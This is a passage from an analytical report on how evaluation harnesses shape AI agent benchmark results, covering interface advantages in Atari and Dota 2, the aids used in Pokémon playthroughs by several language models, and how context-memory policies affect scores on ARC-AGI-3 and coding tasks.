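The program also read the game state directly, as about 16,000 values at each step. OpenAI tried to include only information that a human player could get, but a person has to click around the map to find it, while the program received all of it at once. Berner and colleagues say they provided the state directly because they wanted to study planning instead of vision, and because drawing every frame would have multiplied the cost of training. They did not think the difference gave the program a significant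 advantage, but they did not test this by restricting its view.

Their evidence on reaction time is also weak. They compare OpenAI Five's average reaction time of 217 milliseconds with about 250 milliseconds for a typical person's visual reactions, but note that reliable figures for professionals are hard to find. The program's reaction time also stayed the same whatever was happening in the game, whereas a person who must pick out one event in a crowded fight and decide how to respond would probably need longer than 250 milliseconds.

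OpenAI ended the training run in April 2019 without lifting the restrictions. The victory over OG is strong evidence of skill at the restricted game, but it does not show whether the program could have beaten the same team at ordinary Dota 2.

### Which remedies lasted

Sticky actions became the convention in Atari research, and by 2020 Ecoffet and colleagues called them the community standard and no-ops deprecated. They excluded work tested only with no-ops when they compiled the record score for each of their games. Their criteria did not include the rules on lives or available actions, which suggests that those rules were less widely adopted. Some researchers still used the older tests. DeepMind's Agent57 beat the human benchmark on every game in the standard Atari set that year, but under conditions that Ecoffet and colleagues call easier and mostly deterministic.

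Unlike sticky actions, the limits meant to match human abilities did not become a shared standard. DeepMind capped AlphaStar's rate of action, while OpenAI paid more attention to reaction time, which Berner and colleagues consider the key measure of dexterity in Dota 2. Each choice suited its game, but neither provided a general rule. Sticky actions were easier to adopt because they required setting only one number in software that researchers already used, and they did not depend on any claim about human abilities. To show parity with people, an evaluator has to measure people too, in every respect in which the interface might help the program.

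### Where language-model agents differ

Sticky actions would be a poor remedy for memorised play in ARC-AGI-3. They would break the harness that replays human solutions, but they would also hinder agents that don't replay them. An Atari agent loses only a few milliseconds when an action repeats, whereas a repeated click in FT09 changes a tile's colour a second time, and the agent needs extra moves to correct it. Hidden games are a better defence because recordings of public games don't help an agent play them.

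A language model may also have read a guide to a well-known game before the test begins, whereas DQN learned everything it knew about Space Invaders from training on the game. Sticky actions would not reveal this prior knowledge, because the model could follow the guide's strategy while adjusting to each delay. A good score on a famous game is therefore weaker evidence that a language model can learn than the same score would be for an Atari agent.

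Atari agents trained inside the benchmark, and for comparing models this is their most important difference from language models. Researchers commonly gave the agents 200 million frames, about 38 days of continuous play, so they had time to adapt to whatever interface the rules imposed, as Go-Explore's networks did with sticky actions. A language model's weights stay fixed during a test, so it can't retrain to suit an unfamiliar harness, and some models will already have trained with a similar one. A common interface therefore gave Atari agents a more equal chance than it gives language models.

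## Tools and perception aids in Pokémon runs

Pokémon games became an informal test of language models in 2025, when developers livestreamed Claude, Gemini and GPT models trying to finish them. The player walks through towns, forests and caves, catches creatures called Pokémon and trains them to fight. To finish the game, the player must collect eight gym badges, cross a cave of boulder puzzles called Victory Road and win a last series of battles. A person takes roughly 25 hours to do all this. Reflexes hardly matter, and the 2025 harnesses paused the game while the model thought, so arguments about fairness were about how much of the seeing, remembering and planning the harness did for the model.

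### Three harnesses for nearly the same game

*The PokeAgent Challenge* (Karten, Grigsby et al., 2026) describes the three harnesses roughly as they stood in mid-2025. The table combines that description with *Gemini Plays Pokemon* (2025), in which the developer Joel Zhang explains the harness behind the Gemini stream. All three harnesses also showed the model a screenshot.

| | Claude | Gemini | GPT |
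|---|---|---|---|
| Game | Red | Blue | Red |
| Game data given as text | Location, walkable tiles, party | Object positions, tile types, where the player can walk | Location, party, money, tile colours |
| Minimap | None listed | Text map of explored areas | Built by the model itself |
| Pathfinding | Tool that walks to a chosen tile on the screen | Second copy of Gemini that plans long routes | None listed |
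| Other helper agents | Critic | Critic, boulder-puzzle solver | None listed |
| Notes | Files and a knowledge base | Goals and running summaries | Goal tracker and notepad |

Red and Blue are almost identical, so the choice of game explains little. The harnesses are harder to describe because they kept changing. Joel Zhang modified Gemini's throughout its first run, and the Claude harness also changed fairly often. Karten and colleagues say the Gemini harness had a notepad and tools the model wrote for itself. But in June 2025, Zhang's page still listed notes as a possible future addition, so their entry probably describes a later version.

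Karten and colleagues point out that the Pokémon projects had no shared definition of a step, an action or a turn. If one harness lets the model press ten buttons per step and another allows only one, the first will record fewer steps for the same walk. TechRadar's *GPT-5 just completed Pokémon Red in a new world-record time* still compared the models, reporting that GPT-5 finished in 6,470 steps, or about seven days, and that Claude and Gemini "aren't even close". The faster of Gemini 2.5 Pro's runs had taken 17 days, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet had covered only a small part of the game in 35,000 actions.

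### What each aid takes over

Text from the game's memory makes up for the model's poor perception. According to *Gemini 2.5* (2025), Google's technical report on the model, Gemini 2.5 Pro had trouble using the raw pixels of the Game Boy screen. The harness therefore read the game's memory and labelled each tile as water, ground, grass and so on. It also marked the doors and stairs that lead to other maps. For one portion of the game, Joel Zhang removed the images, and the agent played about as well with only the text.

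The minimap records where the player has been, so the model doesn't have to remember. Gemini's harness stored every tile the agent had explored, counted the visits to each and hid unexplored tiles. In a large cave, the model could look for the edge of the explored area instead of recalling its path, and it was also instructed to explore.

Tools described as pathfinding differ widely in how much of the navigation they do. Claude's tool could walk only to a tile on the current screen, which saved button presses but left the model to decide which way to go. Gemini's pathfinder received the stored map and worked out whole routes through mazes, in extreme cases 150 moves long. It was another copy of Gemini, instructed to simulate a search algorithm in its reasoning and check the path against the map, rather than an actual search program.

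The boulder-puzzle solver was also a copy of Gemini, with instructions that explained how boulders move and how to verify a solution. Joel Zhang added it after Gemini had solved two of Victory Road's four puzzles alone and was making slow progress on the others.

The critic helps when the agent gets stuck without noticing. Every 25 turns, this second copy of Gemini reviewed the recent play, pointed out apparent hallucinations and suggested what to do next. The suggestions came from the model's memory of the game, and Joel Zhang warned that they were often wrong. He considered supplying an outside walkthrough but decided it would be unfair.

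### 813 hours and 406.5 hours

Gemini 2.5 Pro finished Pokémon Blue on May 2, 2025, after 813 hours. Joel Zhang was still building the harness during that run. On May 22, he started a second run with the harness held constant, and Gemini finished in 406.5 hours, half the time.

Gemini had the pathfinder and the boulder-puzzle solver from the start of the second run, but it played long stretches of the first before they existed. These aids are the obvious explanation for the different results, though several other things also changed between the runs.

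The first run used an experimental version of the model from March, and the second used a preview version from May. The prompt also changed, telling the model in the second run to act like someone new to Pokémon. *Gemini 2.5* says this plausibly reduced errors caused by knowledge of other versions of the game. Gemini had earlier spent many hours of play looking for tea to give to a thirsty guard, although the tea exists only in later remakes.

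Luck probably contributed. Gemini needed 17 attempts at the Safari Zone, which ejects the player after 500 steps, in the first run and 5 in the second. The routes also differed, but this put the second run at a disadvantage, because Gemini crossed the Seafoam Islands, an optional dungeon that may be the hardest in the game. In the first run, Joel Zhang also gave Gemini one specific hint, that it had to talk to a certain character twice to get a key.

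With one run of each kind, nobody can say how much of the saving came from the harness. Running the March model in the finished harness would have helped separate the harness's effect from the model's. Google compared several Gemini models in the same harness and found that performance still depended heavily on the model. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a smaller model, often failed to find fairly simple paths. However, Joel Zhang had built the aids around 2.5 Pro's failures, so another model might have needed different ones.

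### Three models in one basic harness

*Research Notes*, by an anonymous author, describes an informal attempt to remove the harness as a confound. The author started from a basic harness released by David Hershey of Anthropic, who runs the Claude stream, and had Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's o3 play Pokémon Red with it.

All three models were very poor at interpreting the screen. In the opening bedroom, they usually headed for the bed or a plant, which they confidently misidentified as the staircase, and they often took 50 to 70 actions to find the real one. The author added aids one at a time. Coordinates printed on the screenshot helped Claude use the navigation tool. Permanent labels for places such as doors stopped it from getting lost on the way back to a building it had already seen. Coloured squares marking where the player could walk reduced collisions with furniture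 and walls. A critic also helped more often than it hurt.

Other aids did little. The author marked every tile each model had already visited, to push it towards new areas, but the models mostly ignored the marks. Advising Claude to perform a "depth-first search", a standard programming method, improved its use of the marks in a forest maze. Letting the models draw their own text maps probably made things worse, because the maps were often inconsistent. The effect of an aid can therefore depend on whether the model uses it and, for maps, on whether the model has to draw them itself.

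No model was clearly the best. Gemini's vision was somewhat better than Claude's, but Claude was better at noticing when an earlier belief made no sense. o3 had some of the best stretches of play, but after misjudging the position of some items by a few tiles, it kept searching in the wrong place for hundreds of actions. Better recall of its context made the error last longer.

This was not a controlled experiment, since the author kept changing the prompts, reported no scores and ran no fixed number of attempts. But the test showed that a shared harness delivering the same information to every model in exactly the same form would have put two of them at a disadvantage. o3 didn't reliably read information that arrived as the result of a tool call, so the author moved it into a separate message. Gemini needed all the text joined together before the image.

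### The PokéAgent Challenge

Karten and colleagues built a more formal comparison around Pokémon Emerald. They describe a harness in five parts:

- state representation (S), the information the model receives about the game;
- tools (T), such as button presses and pathfinding;
- memory (M), what the harness keeps and how it summarises it;
- feedback (F), how the agent finds out whether its actions are working;
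- fine-tuning (Φ), any extra training of the model for the task.

In this scheme, Gemini's tile labels belong to S, its pathfinder to T and its critic to F. The scheme makes harnesses easier to compare, but it has no entry for changes a developer makes during a run, which were a large part of Gemini's first playthrough.

The test runs from the start of the game to the first gym leader and is divided into 15 milestones. Karten and colleagues report that leading models without a harness, meaning without added modules for perception, memory and planning, completed effectively 0% of it. The models wandered, repeated failed actions and got stuck in conversations.

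Results were very different with the PokéAgent harness, in which a central agent keeps a route plan and hands battles, gym puzzles and progress checks to specialised helpers. It can also call A\*, a standard program for finding the shortest path on a map. Karten and colleagues ran five models in this harness. Gemini 3 Flash was the fastest, averaging about 2 hours 24 minutes, compared with 1 hour 22 minutes for an average human player. Claude Sonnet 4.5 also reached every milestone, but its runs took between 6 hours 25 minutes and 20 hours 45 minutes. The game kept running while the models generated their replies, so these times depend on reply speed as well as good decisions, and ranking agents by step count instead can change their order.

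Karten and colleagues tried three coding harnesses, Claude Code, Codex and Google's Gemini CLI, on the same game. These agents had a pathfinding tool and text descriptions of the map, the party and the bag, but they still lost coherence over thousands of decisions, often because they misjudged their progress. The aids for perception and navigation evidently weren't enough. The PokéAgent harness added stored knowledge, progress summaries and a separate agent that reviewed failures, and some combination of these probably explains its better performance.

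The study can't show which feature was responsible, because several changed at once and Karten and colleagues were comparing general coding products with a harness they had built for this game. They also didn't run every model in every harness, so the results can't separate the effects of the model, the harness and the interaction between them. But the failure does show a limit of the coding evidence. Claude Code and a tiny harness performed almost equally in Liu and Han's bug-fixing tests, so nobody could have predicted from that result that Claude Code would do badly in a long game.

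### Agents that build their own aids

*Continual Harness* (Karten, 2026) lets the agent build much of its own harness. The agent can edit its instructions, memory, helper agents and skills, which are short, reusable programs. From time to time, a separate model call rereads the record of play and revises all four without restarting the game.

In Pokémon Red and Emerald, the system started without stored knowledge or game-specific tools. It reached early and middle milestones about as efficiently as a hand-built harness, according to Karten. This is evidence that a model can create much of the help that Joel Zhang had to add himself, but it doesn't show that a model can do so for a whole game.

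Karten and colleagues also tried Continual Harness on the 25 public ARC-AGI-3 games, where Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 20.5% at a cost of $774. The same model scored 8.3% at a cost of $5,674 in Hermes, another harness that can save skills. Saved skills produced 62% of the moves in Continual Harness, while in Hermes the model repeatedly wrote useful programs but almost never saved them.

Karten also reports that Continual Harness used 1.5 times as many moves as humans on the levels it completed, compared with 15.3 times for Hermes. That comparison is misleading because Continual Harness stopped a game when a level took more than five times the human number of moves, so its average could never exceed five, while Hermes could make up to 10,000 moves in a game. The longer limit also raised Hermes's costs, but it can't explain Hermes's lower score, because a level completed in more than five times the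 human number of moves still earns up to 4% credit, and stopping early earns none.

When agents can revise their own harnesses, models that start with the same empty harness will be running different ones after a few hours. Much of that difference is a fair result of the test, since the models produced it, but the designers still decide what the agent can edit and when the revisions happen. Karten acknowledges that the method works best with strong models. A weaker model may save a false rule and keep acting on it.

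### Finishing the game from the screen

By 2026, models could finish Pokémon games with much less help. *A year late Claude finally beats Pokemon* reports that Claude Opus 4.7 completed Pokémon Red in May. Gemini had won about two months earlier with a harness comparable to Claude's. Gemini no longer had the minimap, the ready-made pathfinder or the boulder-puzzle solver, but it could write its own pathfinding programs in Python.

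Opus 4.7's harness had changed as well. Hershey had already removed the critic and some visual hints. For this run, he added tools for zooming in on the screen and for saving screenshots, and the model could press more buttons in one step. The longer sequences make its step count hard to compare with those of earlier Claudes. Opus 4.7 was also lucky to throw away the item that teaches Dig, a move earlier models had used to leave caves when confused, undoing their progress. Nobody has reported how the older models would do in the new harness.

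The next runs used almost no aids. In June 2026, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 Mythos 5* announced that Fable 5 had finished FireRed, a remake of Red, using only screenshots, with no maps, navigation aids or extra game data. In July, OpenAI wrote that GPT-5.6 Sol had also beaten FireRed with a vision-only harness. These runs show that the aids of 2025 are no longer necessary. They don't show which model is better, since neither company published a step count, a cost or a full description of its harness.

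"Vision-only" is also a loose term. In *I replicated the vision-only Pokémon run Anthropic showcased*, the blogger qingze examined nine open-source Pokémon harnesses and found only one that gave the model nothing but screenshots. Some harnesses described as relying on the screen also gave the model coordinates from game memory at every turn.

For a partial replication, qingze wrote a harness that gave Fable 5 a screenshot, its own notes and a tool for pressing buttons, and summarised the history every 20 turns. Fable 5 won the first badge of FireRed in 1,785 turns, for $65. It also had help from its training, which had taught it much of what a walkthrough would. It wrote down that it would need to collect "Oak's Parcel" 141 turns before the game mentioned the item, even though the prompt told it not to rely on what it remembered about Pokémon.

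In *The Brave Wanderer*, qingze tested how much prior knowledge of the game helped by running the same model and harness on a fan-made Pokémon game from January 2026 that was probably absent from the training data. In 2,000 turns, Fable 5 got as far as a person would in 40 to 60 minutes, compared with two and a half to three hours in FireRed. It described itself as blocked 905 times, compared with 264 in FireRed. The new game's harder maps could also explain some of the gap, and each game was run only once.

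Comparisons across developers still cover only short stretches of the game. *SpeedrunBench* (October 2026) measures how many frames of Pokémon Blue an agent needs to win the first badge. Claude Opus 5 took 160,021 frames, GPT-5.6 Sol took 283,474 and Grok 4.6 took 477,140, while Kimi K3 stalled near the start. The human record is about 40,435. A test that recorded only whether an agent won the badge would have given the first three models the same score. Full playthroughs by rival companies' models in one fixed harness would be the obvious way to settle the arguments of 2025, but none seem to have been published.

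### Do the aids only correct poor eyesight?

People who build these harnesses often defend the aids as a way to correct for the models' poor vision. They argue that Pokémon was supposed to test reasoning over a long task, and a model that mistakes a bed for a staircase never gets far enough to show its reasoning. Joel Zhang defends the minimap on similar grounds, arguing that people form mental maps as they play and the models of 2025 couldn't.

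Gemini 2.5 Pro played about as well without images, so text could replace its sight, but Claude's progress depended heavily on vision. Opus 4.5 and 4.6 both got stuck in Victory Road, where the player has to push boulders onto floor switches that the models seemed unable to see. Opus 4.7 could see the switches, even without a zoom tool, and finished the game.

Perception aids did not fix every failure. In *Research Notes*, all three models remained hopeless at any route more complicated than a straight line, even with coordinates and coloured squares on the screen. When the author replaced the screenshot with an exact map of obstacles from game memory, they still couldn't turn it into a usable map of the area. A viewer commenting on *A year late Claude finally beats Pokemon* also disputes the story about the switches, saying that Opus 4.6 often noticed that the tile looked different, sometimes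 even suggested that it might be a switch, and then dismissed it as decoration. If the viewer is right, poor reasoning caused some of the apparent perception failures.

One way to sort the aids is by whether they would help a person who can see the screen perfectly. Tile labels and coordinates would add almost nothing, so they are reasonable substitutes for sight. A minimap that counts visits would help many people in a large cave. A pathfinder would solve the maze for them, and the boulder-puzzle solver would solve the puzzles in Victory Road. The argument that the aids only make up for poor vision therefore holds for the labels and coordinates, but not for the minimap, pathfinder or puzzle solver.

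The engineer deserves only part of the credit for what a helper agent does. Gemini's pathfinder and puzzle solver were themselves Gemini, and Gemini 2.5 Flash did much worse with the same help, so the planning skill came from the model. The harness supplied an exact map, a narrowly defined problem and instructions for checking the answer. The PokéAgent harness also does the planning, using ordinary code to find the route with A\*, which would work equally well for any model. A score from that harness is therefore little evidence of whether the model could have found the route itself.

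A team can limit what its agent sees and still do some of the agent's planning. In the PokéAgent competition, the team Deepest let its agent use only the parts of the map it had already seen, but also gave it a written guide to where to go next and which starting Pokémon would do best against the first gym leader.

Fable 5's run through the fan-made game suggests that navigation takes more than sharp vision and a good route planner. About a quarter of the way through the run, the model stood in front of a Pokémon Center, the building where players heal their team, correctly described its appearance and walked on. Nearly five hours later, a character sent it to that building, but it went back to its starting base instead. When the run ended, the model was still guessing in its notes where the Pokémon Center might be.

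## What the agent can remember between steps

Whether a model can use something it saw hours earlier, such as the Pokémon Center that Fable 5 walked past, depends partly on whether the harness still shows it to the model or lets the model look it up.

In ARC-AGI-3, this problem arises within minutes. The official harness that OpenAI criticised limits the history to 175,000 characters. A board written as text has 4,096 cells, so the history holds about 42 boards. A move that sets off an animation can return up to seven frames, so six such moves may fill the history. In *When the Harness Decides Success*, Lencevicius (2026) ran four of the games with a limit of 175,000 tokens, and the harness had to summarise the history about every six moves.

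### What happens when the window fills

Suppose an agent learns what clicks do during the tutorial level of FT09. On a later level, it plans a series of five clicks in its private reasoning, and its context window fills after the second click.

Under truncation, the harness deletes the oldest turns until the rest fit in the context window. It deletes the tutorial level first, along with the evidence of what clicks do. The window also stays nearly full for the rest of the run, which OpenAI says can slightly impair performance.

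Under compaction, the harness has a model, usually the agent's own, summarise the history, and the run continues from that summary. Some harnesses also keep the latest turns word for word. The summary omits whatever the model did not predict would be needed, and each new summary is partly a summary of the last one. Summarisation can also fail. In three of Lencevicius's runs, the model returned an empty reply four times in a row because its reasoning had used up the 8,192 tokens allowed for the reply.

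Model-written notes, whether in replies or in a file, contain only what the model thought worth writing down. The Standard harness prompts for notes in replies with the instruction "Include any context you want to carry forward in your reply". These notes are part of the visible history, so once older history is truncated, a rule from the first level remains only if the model keeps copying it into newer replies. Notes in a file last longer.

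Reasoning replay would preserve the three remaining clicks and the deduction behind them, but the old reasoning takes up space in the context window. The harness still has to truncate or compact, and compaction may reduce the reasoning to a few lines in a summary.

An external log like PRO-LONG's avoids the choice of what to keep because nothing in it is deleted, but the model can use an old fact only if it searches for it and finds it. PRO-LONG's log also includes a short plan for each action, but not the private reasoning behind it.

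### Facts that appear only once

Lencevicius built PersistGym-lite, a generator of short synthetic tasks, to test when these losses matter. In each episode, the agent receives a fact, carries out some routine steps, and later needs the fact to choose one of ten options, so guessing succeeds 10% of the time.

The generator varies three things: whether the agent sees the fact directly or derives it from clues, whether a lookup action can show the fact again, and whether the evidence is still inside a truncated window when the agent needs it. Each of 200 templates produces one episode for each of the eight combinations, and every harness is tested on the same episodes. Lencevicius published the hypotheses and main tests in the project's repository before the first paid run.

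GPT-6 Luna, a low-cost OpenAI model, played both with its full history and with a 24,000-token window. Claude Haiku 5.5, a small Anthropic model, then repeated the main comparison on the same templates. Neither model could see its earlier reasoning. The table covers episodes in which the agent saw the fact directly, but too early for a truncated window to still include it.

| Model and harness | Fact appears only once | Agent can look it up again |
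|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna, full history | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-6 Luna, truncated window | 7.5% | 100% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5, full history | 100% | 99% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5, truncated window | 0% | 100% |

GPT-6 Luna scored 100% when it could look up a truncated fact and 7.5% when the fact was permanently deleted, a difference of 92.5 points (90% interval 89.5 to 95.5). The low score is unsurprising, since a model can't use a fact that the harness has deleted. The 100% is more informative. GPT-6 Luna made 201 lookups in 200 episodes, so it could detect that information was missing and retrieve it.

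Haiku scored 0% because it never chose an option when the fact was gone, whereas GPT-6 Luna nearly always guessed. Both models had lost the same information, but a benchmark that gives credit for lucky guesses would rank GPT-6 Luna higher here.

The planned statistical analysis of GPT-6 Luna first returned "inconclusive" because of limits in the code, which Lencevicius fixed after seeing the results. The fix matters little because the gap is so large, with 15 successes in one cell and 200 in the other. A separate control rules out the alternative explanation that spreading a task over many turns itself hurts performance. GPT-6 Luna answered 399 of 400 questions correctly in a conversation and all 400 when given the same episodes as a single prompt.

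Inviting the agent to take notes helped less than one might expect. With a truncated context window and the Standard harness's instruction, GPT-6 Luna scored 28.5% on facts that appeared once. Its notes contained the fact in 21.5% of episodes, and it used the fact in all of those episodes. Guessing in the other episodes would account for the rest of the score.

Compaction with notes raised success to 43% for facts the model had seen and to 92% for facts it had derived from clues. A plausible explanation is that models tend to write down conclusions they had to work out, but treat facts shown in passing as routine detail. Lencevicius labels this comparison exploratory.

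Truncation raised costs even when it didn't reduce success. The truncated runs used 10% to 16% fewer tokens than the full-history runs but cost roughly three to four times as much with GPT-6 Luna. Providers charge less for input that begins with the same text as an earlier request, and deleting the oldest turns changes that beginning.

### Splitting the ARC-AGI-3 gap

The Standard and Provider Adapter harnesses differ in how they handle a full context window, whether they invite the agent to take notes, and whether they replay its earlier reasoning. OpenAI's experiment changed two of these together and reported only the combined effect. Lencevicius tried to separate the effects of all three by running Gemini 3.8 Flash, at its high reasoning setting, in four configurations scored by RHAE.

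| Configuration | Full window | Notes invited | Reasoning replay | FT09 | SB26 | R11L | CD82 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Truncation | Yes | No | 18.11 | 5.44 | 6.45 | 6.94 | 9.24 |
| Compaction with notes | Compaction | Yes | No | 100.00 | 100.00 | 11.21 | 41.11 | 63.08 |
| Compaction without notes | Compaction | No | No | 18.06 | 100.00 | 14.29 | 12.95 | 36.32 |
| Provider Adapter | Compaction | No | Yes | 100.00 | 100.00 | 14.29 | 73.02 | 71.83 |

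Lencevicius divides the change in the mean at each step by the 62.59-point gap between the first and last means. The resulting shares are 86% for replacing truncation with compaction, −43% for removing the invitation to take notes, and 57% for adding reasoning replay.

Results differed widely between games, which the averages don't show. On SB26, compaction closed the whole gap, with or without notes. On R11L, the model cleared two of six levels in every configuration, so something other than memory limited it. The large shares for notes and replay come almost entirely from FT09 and CD82.

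### Why the order matters

The replay share is large partly because Lencevicius removed the notes first. The Provider Adapter doesn't include an invitation to write notes, so the invitation had to be removed at some point, and removing it earlier meant that the last step added only replay. But notes and replay both carry the model's conclusions from one move to the next, so each probably helps more when the other is missing.

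Going directly from compaction with notes to the Provider Adapter gains 8.75 points, or 14% of the gap. Dividing those points between notes and replay requires a configuration with both, which Lencevicius didn't run. If that configuration had scored 80, the total gap would be the same, but adding replay before removing the notes would have gained 16.92 points, or 27% of the gap instead of 57%, and the share for notes would have been −13% instead of −43%.

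*VISTA* (Han, Hu and colleagues, 2026) shows the same problem in measured scores. It started from the official harness's published result for GPT-5.6 Sol on the 25 public games and added one component after another.

| Harness, each row adding to the last | RHAE | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Official harness, boards as text | 13.33 | |
| Boards as images | 47.32 | 33.99 |
| Higher action and time limits | 51.66 | 4.34 |
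| Continuous conversation with compaction | 65.82 | 14.16 |
| Two note files | 70.05 | 4.23 |
| Archive of every past frame, which the model can reopen | 94.10 | 24.05 |
| Exact pixel values | 99.00 | 4.90 |

When Han and colleagues put text boards back into the finished harness, it performed about as well as it had with images, even though the 34-point gain from images had made them seem the most valuable component. This may be because a text board takes about 4,000 tokens and an image about 308, so images leave room for far more history. If so, part of the 34-point gain came from letting the agent remember more, and that part shrank once the harness had an archive. The note files added only 4 points here, compared with 27 in Lencevicius's study, although the model, the games and the order all differed.

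### How firm the shares are

The replay share depends on which run of FT09 counts. In the configuration with compaction but no notes, the first run ended in an error. The second also ended in an error, but only after the model had cleared five of six levels and scored 71.43. After seeing that score, Lencevicius raised the limit on summary length and allowed one replacement run. In that run, the model cleared three levels and scored 18.06, the figure in the table.

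Counting the earlier run would lower the replay share from 57% to 35%. Lencevicius registered a prediction that replay would account for at least half of the gap, and this holds only without the earlier run.

Ordinary variation between runs is just as troubling. Each score in the table comes from one counted run. FT09 was run twice in the Standard configuration because the model's replies were slow the first time. They were equally slow the second time, but the two runs scored 58.17 and 18.11. Each configuration's mean covers four games, so a 40-point swing in one game moves the mean by 10 points, more than the difference between compaction with notes and the Provider Adapter.

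Lencevicius used the only four public games that were affordable, had a published gap of at least 20 points between the two harnesses, and had a Standard run that ended normally. The shares therefore describe games on which the Provider Adapter was already known to help, not a random sample. Slow replies may also have widened the gap, because two of the counted Standard runs hit a 12-hour time limit. But when Lencevicius scored only the first 150 moves of each run, the gap was still 54 points.

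The result for the first step is the most robust. Using the higher FT09 score would raise the Standard mean to 19.25 and narrow the gap, but compaction with notes would still recover 83% of it. This matters for fair comparisons because the model writes the summary and notes as ordinary text, so an evaluator could apply the same method to every provider's model without access to private reasoning.

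Published runs of the same model on all 25 public games also fit the idea that losses build up. With the Standard harness, the model cleared 83% of the first and second levels it reached, but only 58% of the levels it reached from level four onwards. With the Provider Adapter, it cleared 94% and 84%. Lencevicius warns that these rates are largely another measure of where each run stopped, and that they can't show whether the Provider Adapter's advantage grows.

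### PRO-LONG's searchable log

Fox and colleagues measured what a complete log adds by comparing PRO-LONG with the same coding agent without the log. This baseline was already much better equipped than the Standard harness, since it could run code, save its own notes, and keep about 250,000 tokens in context before compaction. With at most 500 moves per game, the log still added between 15.7 and 21.0 percentage points, depending on the model. GPT-5.5's score rose from 24.0% to 41.2%.

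Two further tests suggest that the log itself produced most of the gain. When Fox and colleagues erased the agent's own files before every model call, PRO-LONG's score barely moved, from 41.2% to 40.7%, while the baseline fell from 24.0% to 19.9%. When they made Codex compact at 64,000 tokens instead of 244,000, PRO-LONG scored 44.3%, within its normal variation, while the baseline got steadily worse. Halving the context window with VISTA's archive of frames lowered the score by only 0.4 points, so the size of the window matters much less when the agent has a complete record outside it.

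The log is of little use to an agent that can't search it well. GPT-5.5 scored 23.1% when it could only read files, about the same as the baseline with all its tools and no log. Adding text search raised the score to 27.2%, and adding Python raised it to 38.3%. A model that writes poor search code would therefore gain less from the log, so in a comparison of models, the log would raise some scores more than others.

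PRO-LONG's results for individual games seem to conflict with Lencevicius's. The log raised GPT-5.5's score from 34.2% to 100% on m0r0, a maze in which the player moves two blocks at once. But it added little on SB26 and CD82, where, according to Fox and colleagues, the current board largely shows how the puzzle works. In Lencevicius's results, however, Gemini 3.8 Flash went from 5.44 to 100 on SB26 when compaction replaced truncation.

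The different baselines probably explain this. The coding agent without a log could already keep a long history and write notes, which was enough for SB26. Lencevicius's Standard configuration dropped old turns without summarizing them. So a game may require some memory but not a complete record, and the measured value of a memory feature depends on what memory the agent already had.

The form of the memory can matter as well as its completeness. When Zeng and colleagues changed Schema so that the model described the game's rules in prose instead of writing them as a program, Opus 4.8's score on the ten hardest public games fell from 72.9% to 58.8%. On one level, where the player joins rotating pieces, the model using prose kept revisiting the same rules and took 1,219 moves, compared with 279 with full Schema.

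### Coding, office and household tasks

Coding agents can usually keep working after they lose earlier context, because the code stays on disk. *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents* (Fan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested four open models with five memory policies and four context window sizes. One policy left the context unchanged and ended the run when the window filled. The others replaced old tool outputs with short stubs, summarised old turns, or did both.

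On SWE-bench Verified, managing the context beat leaving it unmanaged by an average of 35.7 points with a 32,000-token window. The advantage fell to 15.9 points at 64,000 tokens, 5.5 at 96,000 and 2.7 at 128,000. Most of it came from preventing crashes when the context overflowed the window. Without management, 78.7% of runs overflowed the 32,000-token window and 8.7% overflowed the 128,000-token window. The control condition in *Same Model, Different Harness* (2026) also stops when the transcript fills the window, so a comparison with it partly measures the effect of being cut off.

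The policies that managed the context had similar success rates. Two of them let the agent recall the full text behind a stub, but agents seldom did so, and adding recall to the stubs changed accuracy by less than half a point on average. The apparent conflict with PRO-LONG's result may come from the difference in tasks. A coding agent that has lost the contents of a file can open the file again, whereas an agent playing ARC-AGI-3 may have no easy way to see an earlier board.

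Private reasoning follows a similar pattern. *When Can Agents Forget Their Reasoning?* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) reports that, in fixed test situations, deleting all of an agent's earlier reasoning lowered a rule-based score from 0.872 to 0.675. Once the agent had written the relevant code to disk, clearing its later reasoning made no difference. When the experimenters hid an error message the agent had already seen, it ran another command and got the same error again.

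Wang and colleagues also found that deleting an agent's old reasoning can help. When the harness removed all of it, average reward on 80 mixed work tasks rose from 62.7 to 71.8 out of 100. Most of the gain came from security tasks, so the result may not apply widely.

The same memory feature can also affect models differently. *LOCA-bench* (Zeng, Huang and He, 2026) tested agents on tasks that required gathering information from emails, spreadsheets and databases. With a tool for saving notes to files, Gemini 3 Flash went from solving 16 of 75 tasks to 23, and GPT-5.2 went from 29 to 33, while DeepSeek-V3.2 dropped from 8 to 6. Some of these differences are small enough to be luck, and the models are old. In the same study, models with short context windows repeated tool calls to recover deleted information, as GPT-6 Luna did.

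Results on household tasks are harder to explain by whether the agent can look again. In *Plans Fade Fast*, Mehta and Datta (2026) had Llama 3.1 70B find and move objects in ALFWorld, a simulated house described in text. The model succeeded in 56.7% of runs with its full history, but in 22.0% when the harness kept only the instructions and the four latest messages. The success rate was 20.7% when the harness also kept the agent's original plan, and 24.7% when it reminded the agent of the plan.

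An agent can usually reopen a cupboard, so it could have recovered much of the missing information. But with only four messages in view, it may not remember which cupboards it has already opened, and a plan written at the start wouldn't list them. The study can't establish the cause, because the policies left different amounts of text in view and Mehta and Datta no longer have the records needed to calculate margins of error.

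### When forgetting decides the result

Memory policy matters little when the context window rarely fills, or when the agent can notice what is missing and easily retrieve it. Coding with a 128,000-token window usually meets these conditions. Changing the policy then mostly affects time and money, and is unlikely to change how models compare.

Truncation can make an agent fail by deleting the only record of something it saw once or worked out for itself and still needs. A stronger model may avoid this by writing better notes, but no model can use a fact that is no longer in its input or its environment. A low score under truncation is therefore weak evidence that a model reasons badly on long tasks.

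ARC-AGI-3 lies between these cases. An agent that has forgotten what a control does can usually press it again, and it can restart a level to see the opening board. Both actions use moves, which lowers its RHAE.

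## Limits on actions, tokens, time and money

An agent that forgets a rule can use up moves, tokens, time and money recovering it. An evaluator who limits one of these decides which kind of waste counts against the agent.

Every limit favours some agents over others. A limit on actions favours agents that think for a long time before each action, while a time limit favours those that act quickly and learn from the results. A token limit favours agents that write little, and a spending limit favours those whose provider charges less per token.

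### One pair of agents, four limits

METR (2026) describes an agent's ability with a curve of its score against the money, time or tokens it uses. The paper usually draws these curves as rising quickly and then levelling off, more so than the curves for people, because METR thinks this is accurate for most tasks today. Comparing an agent with a person requires a unit that applies to both, such as dollars.

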